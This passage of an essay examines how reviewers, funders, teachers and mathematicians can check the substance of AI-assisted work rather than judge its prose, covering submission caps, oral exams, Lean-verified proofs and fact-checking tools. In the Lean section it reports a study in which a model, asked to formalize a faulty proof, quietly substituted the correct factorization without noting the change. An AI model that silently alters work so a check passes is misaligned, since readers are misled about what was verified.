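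Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports of software flaws had practically disappeared by October. Every recent report had involved AI, and most were accurate but hundreds of lines long. Length and detail no longer show that somebody spent days on the problem. Many reports also included a short program that triggers the flaw. Writing one used to be laborious but now takes "a prompt or two", so it is no longer harder for someone who hasn't studied the problem than for someone who has. But maintainers can still check the report independently by running the program.

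A signal that separates good reports from bad ones doesn't help a reader who has too many good ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at reports submitted after 25 November until he had published updated lists of known errors. Judging by a random sample, the vast majority of recent reports described errors that other readers had already found.

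### Submission caps and outside review

A cap on submissions makes people choose their best work. It doesn't affect a researcher with one good idea, but it severely restricts someone who would otherwise send 40 applications. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, introduced a cap after AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (NIH, 2025) has limited each lead investigator to six applications a year. Under the same policy, NIH rejects applications "substantially developed by AI", but this rule is much harder to enforce because proving who wrote an application is harder than counting how many someone has sent.

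The number of NIH applications has kept rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 funding round and more than 35,000 for January 2027, with some of that round's deadlines still to come. Review panels now discuss 30–35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half, partly because of a backlog from the 2025 lapse in government funding.

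This doesn't show that the cap failed, because the total might have been higher without it. NIH expected the cap to affect relatively few people, and it can't stop a small increase by everyone else. Suppose 50 investigators would have sent 40 applications each. A cap of six removes 1,700 applications. If 10,000 others each send three instead of two, they add 10,000 applications while staying well below the limit.

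A cap also works only if it is hard for one person to use several identities. NIH can count applications by named investigator, whereas a banned curl reporter could return under a new name. In October 2026, curl nevertheless limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 24. Some contributors seemed not to understand the changes their AI agents had written.

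Since October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint site arXiv has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). arXiv said many of the papers it had been receiving were "little more than annotated bibliographies", as quoted in 404 Media's *arXiv Changes Rules After Getting Spammed With AI-Generated 'Research' Papers*. Authors can't produce an acceptance themselves, so it serves as an independent check, but it is only as good as the peer review behind it. The rule also moves work to reviewers who are already overloaded and increasingly use language models themselves.

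Some papers will go elsewhere. Stanford authors affected by the rule can post their preprints in the Stanford Digital Repository instead. Researchers at universities without such a service have fewer options.

### Track records and newcomers

A track record is harder to fake than an application letter because it takes time to build and other people write it after seeing the work. It also gives people a reason to stay honest. If a freelancer's reputation is worth $2,000 in future earnings, they would lose money by ruining it to cheat a client out of $500.

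Someone who plans to leave a site next week has less reason to protect their reputation there. A fraudster can also buy an established account, get friends to write reviews or break into a trusted colleague's mailbox. A record protects readers only if not having one counts against the sender. Stenberg found that the reputation system on HackerOne, the platform curl used for security reports, wasn't enough to keep junk out, presumably because someone with a bad record could start again without one.

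But penalizing people for having no history also shuts out honest newcomers, who can't get work without the reviews they would earn by working. Freelancer.com's shift to reputation probably made this worse. One remedy is to let anyone start somewhere mistakes do little harm. GitHub's new scheme does something like this, with a public programme for anyone and a separate invitation-only tier for researchers.

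Another remedy is a small paid trial. Suppose half the newcomers who apply for a job are good, and each trial costs $30, including the time to assess it. Good workers pass 90% of the time and weak ones 20%. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and a newcomer who passes has an 82% chance of being good. The employer needs an average of 1.8 trials to find someone who passes, which costs about $55. This cuts the chance of a bad hire from 50% to 18%, so it pays for itself if a bad hire costs more than about $170.

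Paying for the trial matters because an unpaid one favours people who can afford to work for nothing. The task also has to resemble the job, because if a chatbot can complete the trial but not the job, weak workers will pass as often as good ones. One solution is to use a small piece of the real project and allow the same tools the worker would use on the job.

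## Can checking the content replace judging the prose?

A reader who can test a claim directly has little reason to judge it by its wording. Some tests are quick, such as calling a bank to ask whether it sent an email. Finding out whether a student understands her own essay takes longer, and the only sure way to find out whether a research plan will work is to carry it out.

### Questioning students and watching them write

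In an oral exam, the examiner asks a student to explain a step in her argument or apply it to a new case. A student who has memorised a chatbot's essay can't easily prepare for these follow-up questions.

A 15-minute oral exam for each of 200 students takes 50 hours of staff time, while marking 200 essays at 20 minutes each takes 67 hours. The exam therefore saves 17 hours if it replaces the essay, but increases staff time by 75% if it is added to it.

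A quicker option is to question a few students, chosen at random, about essays they have already handed in. Suppose a student who submits a machine-written essay gains 10 marks if she isn't caught and loses 60 if she is. If the conversations always expose cheating, she loses marks on average once the examiner questions more than one student in seven. That is about 29 of the 200 students, or five hours of ten-minute conversations.

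In *Oral versus written assessments* (2012), Mark Huxham and colleagues randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions aloud or on paper. The students who answered aloud got clearly higher marks. No particular group seemed disadvantaged, though students tended to be more nervous about oral exams. Examiners may prompt students or mark more generously face to face, so the higher marks don't show that the oral exam measured knowledge better. Testing that would require comparing both formats with a third measure of what the students knew.

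Software can conduct the exam too. At New York University in late 2025, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos had a voice agent question 36 students for about 25 minutes each, and three language models marked the transcripts. The exam cost about $15 in total, so money is no longer much of an obstacle. In a survey, 70% of students agreed that the exam tested their understanding, though their opinions are weak evidence that it did. 83% found it more stressful than a written exam, and only 13% preferred it.

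Oral exams also bring back surface cues. A human examiner hears accents and hesitations, and may mistake a confident manner for knowledge.

Supervised writing avoids this and takes little staff time, since one person can watch a hundred students. In the mathematics classes in China, supervised midterms predicted final exam scores better than homework did. But a supervised exam is a poor test of weeks of reading and revision, and time limits penalise slow writers, probably including many who are writing in a second language.

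Teachers can try to keep the take-home essay by using drafting records. The student writes in a program that saves every change, and the teacher looks for long passages that appear all at once. The record shows how the words got into the document, but not who thought of them. At 40 words a minute, a student can retype a chatbot's 2,000-word essay in 50 minutes, and software could do the typing for her, with pauses and corrections. An honest student who drafts in another program and pastes in the result looks guilty. The record may be more useful for finding questions to discuss with the student, such as why she dropped a paragraph.

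### Rerunning code and looking up references

A reviewer who has a study's data and code can run the analysis again and compare the results with the paper, but often the code doesn't run. Ana Trisovic and colleagues tried to run more than 9,000 files from Harvard's public data archive for *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022). The files were written in R, a language for statistics. Errors stopped 74% of them, and automatic repairs to common problems reduced the failure rate to 56%.

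A crash when running a paper's code is weak evidence against its finding, because the cause may just be a missing file or an outdated software package. A successful run can expose a table that doesn't follow from the data, but if the authors invented the data, the code will still reproduce the published numbers.

Checking that a reference exists takes seconds. William Walters and Esther Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the references supplied by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those supplied by GPT-4 did not exist. Like a tortured phrase, an invented reference is strong evidence of carelessness, since the author can hardly have read a paper that doesn't exist. Models that can search the web presumably invent far fewer references, so the absence of invented ones is only weak evidence of care. Checking that a real source supports the sentence citing it takes much longer, because somebody has to read the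 source.

### A proof that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a computer can check an entire argument. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which calculations have shortcuts.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the problem through two functions of a square grid of numbers. If the top row is $a, b$ and the bottom row is $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. On larger grids the two functions still differ only in their signs. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 quintillion products to add up, but the determinant has a shortcut whose number of steps grows only as a polynomial in the size of the grid. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. According to Anthropic's, any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least

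$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

steps for large $n$-by-$n$ grids, where $c$ is a positive constant. A polynomial $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$ (with logarithms to base 2), so the bound overtakes it once $(\log n)^{1/3}$ exceeds $k/c$. This happens eventually for every $k$.

Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules, so persuasive wording makes no difference. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's version is about 73,000 lines long and accompanies a 70-page paper that lists Claude as its only author.

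Mathematicians therefore had a strong reason to accept the theorem before any had worked through the argument. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that the Lean code certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal normally requires.

Lean can also confirm a correct result when the prose is terrible. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper came with a Lean proof, but a reviewer who judged it by the prose might well have rejected it.

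### What a reader still has to check in Lean

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code. Somebody still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \geq 3: \quad a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

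In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This slip is harmless, because Lean would reject any proof of the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author also required $n \leq 2$ by mistake, no number would meet both conditions, so the statement would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

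For VP ≠ VNP, a reader has to confirm that the code defines the permanent correctly and rules out computing it in any polynomial number of steps. The definition of a calculation must also allow it to reuse intermediate results. Otherwise the theorem would cover only a weaker kind of calculation, which would be a much smaller achievement.

The reader can skip the proof, which is most of the code, but even the definitions can be long. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a library of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, carries a notice that humans still need to check whether the formal statements match the informal ones.

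OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. Still, the presence of Lean code is itself a surface cue, and a reader who took it to mean that Lean had checked the main result would be wrong in about 13% of these cases.

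Even when the statements match, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem says that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at $x = 0$. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without noting the change, and the code passed. A reader who thought the Lean check confirmed the written proof would have accepted the wrong factorization.

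Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper relies on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify every step of the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

Someone also has to check that the code contains no unproved steps or extra assumptions, and then run it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could run the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

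Writing such a proof also takes a lot of effort, though much less than it used to. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines to formalize the theorem. Steps that a mathematician would skip can take a lot of work. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a computer can quickly carry out a few simple operations on strings of ones and zeros. The author had left this out of an earlier written proof because it is so obvious, but it is very complicated to state and prove in Lean.

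A checked proof also doesn't give its readers understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. Similarly, a student can hand in a correct essay without understanding it.

Lean can also help with marking, at least in mathematics. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and looks for mistakes. Experts reviewed 137 of the proofs. The system rarely passed a faulty or incomplete proof, but it reported errors in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs and called another 4 incomplete. A pass is good evidence that a proof is right, but a teacher should check a failed proof before taking off marks. The system probably fails correct proofs because it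 mistranslates them into Lean.

### Checking a model's answer claim by claim

A rater can split a chatbot's answer into separate claims and look up each one, even though most answers can't be turned into a formal proof. A confident tone then matters less, because the rater judges a claim such as "the bridge opened in 1932" without the prose around it.

Checking an answer with 20 claims takes 40 minutes at two minutes per claim, while reading it takes perhaps one minute. Software can do the checking more cheaply. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei and colleagues had a language model split answers into claims and check each with web searches. Its verdicts matched those of crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the model right in 76. Using the model also cost less than a twentieth as much as using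 crowdworkers.

Checking claims separately misses omissions and faulty inferences. Every sentence about a drug can be true while the answer leaves out its most dangerous side effect. A conclusion can also fail to follow from the true statements used to support it.

A critique written by another model can point raters to such gaps. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the model reported fewer false problems than the model did alone. A critique is itself fluent text from a language model, so it helps most when it points to something the rater can check, such as a line of code that fails on a particular input.

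### A display of supported claims

Raters and ordinary readers could also see the results of such checks next to the text. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a sidebar that shows how many of a text's claims have support (for example, "5/5") and lists the sources. They call the underlying score *provenance density*.

To calculate it, a language model splits the text into claims, and a search engine looks for three sources for each. A source's weight is its reputation multiplied by the cube of its match with the claim. Reputation is 1 for sites such as Wikipedia, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit and 0.5 for most others. The match is the share of the claim's capitalised keywords that appear in the search result. The score is

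$$D = (1 - P)\,\tanh\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\text{claims}}\Big(\sum_{\text{sources}} \text{weight}\Big)^{1.2}\right)$$

The tanh function keeps the score below 1. The model answers the same question five times, and the inconsistency penalty $P$ is the share of answer pairs that contradict each other.

If a text has five claims, each with three reputable sources that match every keyword, and $P$ is 0, its score is 0.999. If the sources match only half the keywords, the score drops to 0.30. The name "density" is misleading because the formula adds the support without dividing by the number of claims. Adding twenty unsupported claims to the first text would leave its score at 0.999.

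The team tested the sidebar on 81 people who were not experts on the topics. Each person rated three short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual), one with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with the sidebar. Some texts were accurate, and others were made up in the same scholarly style, such as a history of silk that included a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty".

| What readers saw | Average rating of false texts | Average rating of true texts | Difference |
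|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Provenance sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a label, readers did not reliably tell false texts from true ones (p = .43). But this result rests on few ratings, because each person rated only one unlabelled text. If the three groups were equal in size, 54 people rated a false text and 27 a true one. The p-value implies that the difference in ratings plausibly lies between about 1.7 points in favour of the false texts and 0.7 points in favour of the true one. The study can therefore rule out a large ability to tell these texts apart, but readers may still have a small one.

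The unlabelled true text was also on a different topic, quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and matcha tea. If most people find quantum computing less believable than tea, this could have hidden some real ability to tell true texts from false ones. And because every text was fluent, the experiment can't show that fluency misled anyone, though readers who had never studied Chinese history had little else to judge by.

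The sidebar made a large difference, but it was always right because Zhang and colleagues set it by hand, giving true texts high scores and false ones zeros. The experiment therefore shows how much readers rely on such a display, and they would probably rely on a wrong one too. If ratings depended only on the sidebar, and it showed high scores for half the true texts and half the false ones, both kinds would average about 6.0.

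The real score is not much better than that. The team calculated it for 200 answers by GPT-4o mini, an old model. Another model judged that 41 of them contained false claims. A random correct answer had a 53.5% chance of scoring higher than a random false one, compared with 50% for guessing. Support in search results was no help by itself (47%), because popular misconceptions have plenty of sources. The consistency check did slightly better, at 60%. It reached 92% on questions about recent events, but only three of those answers were false.

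### Can language models judge the substance?

If language models could judge quality well, they could check far more work than people have time for. LLM reviewers of scientific papers already agree fairly well with human reviewers, but hesitant wording lowers the scores they give. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment at an earlier stage, before anyone has done the research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. Because the same model wrote all the proposals, polish should be little help in telling which one is better.

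The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time. The team estimates that another expert would do so 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible.

With only 92 pairs, 60% means about 55 right answers. A model that guessed would score at least that high about 4% of the time, and if 20 models guessed independently, there would be a more than 50% chance that at least one did. Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of completing tasks on their own.

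The experts are an uncertain standard too. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little computation and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both scores. No one carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with the opinions of experts, who may be wrong.

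*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a benchmark that replaces expert opinion with how quickly a paper collects citations. This measure relies on what happened after publication, but citations also depend on how fashionable the topic is and how well known the authors are.

Checking the content can replace judging the prose when the content is practical to test. If a report of a software flaw includes a program meant to trigger it, a maintainer can run the program and get the same result however badly the report is written. A funder with 300 research proposals can't test them all by carrying them out. Pilot studies would help with some, but for the rest the funder has little to go on except the text and the author's record, so a clear, confident proposal will probably still have an advantage that doesn't come from the quality of its ideas.
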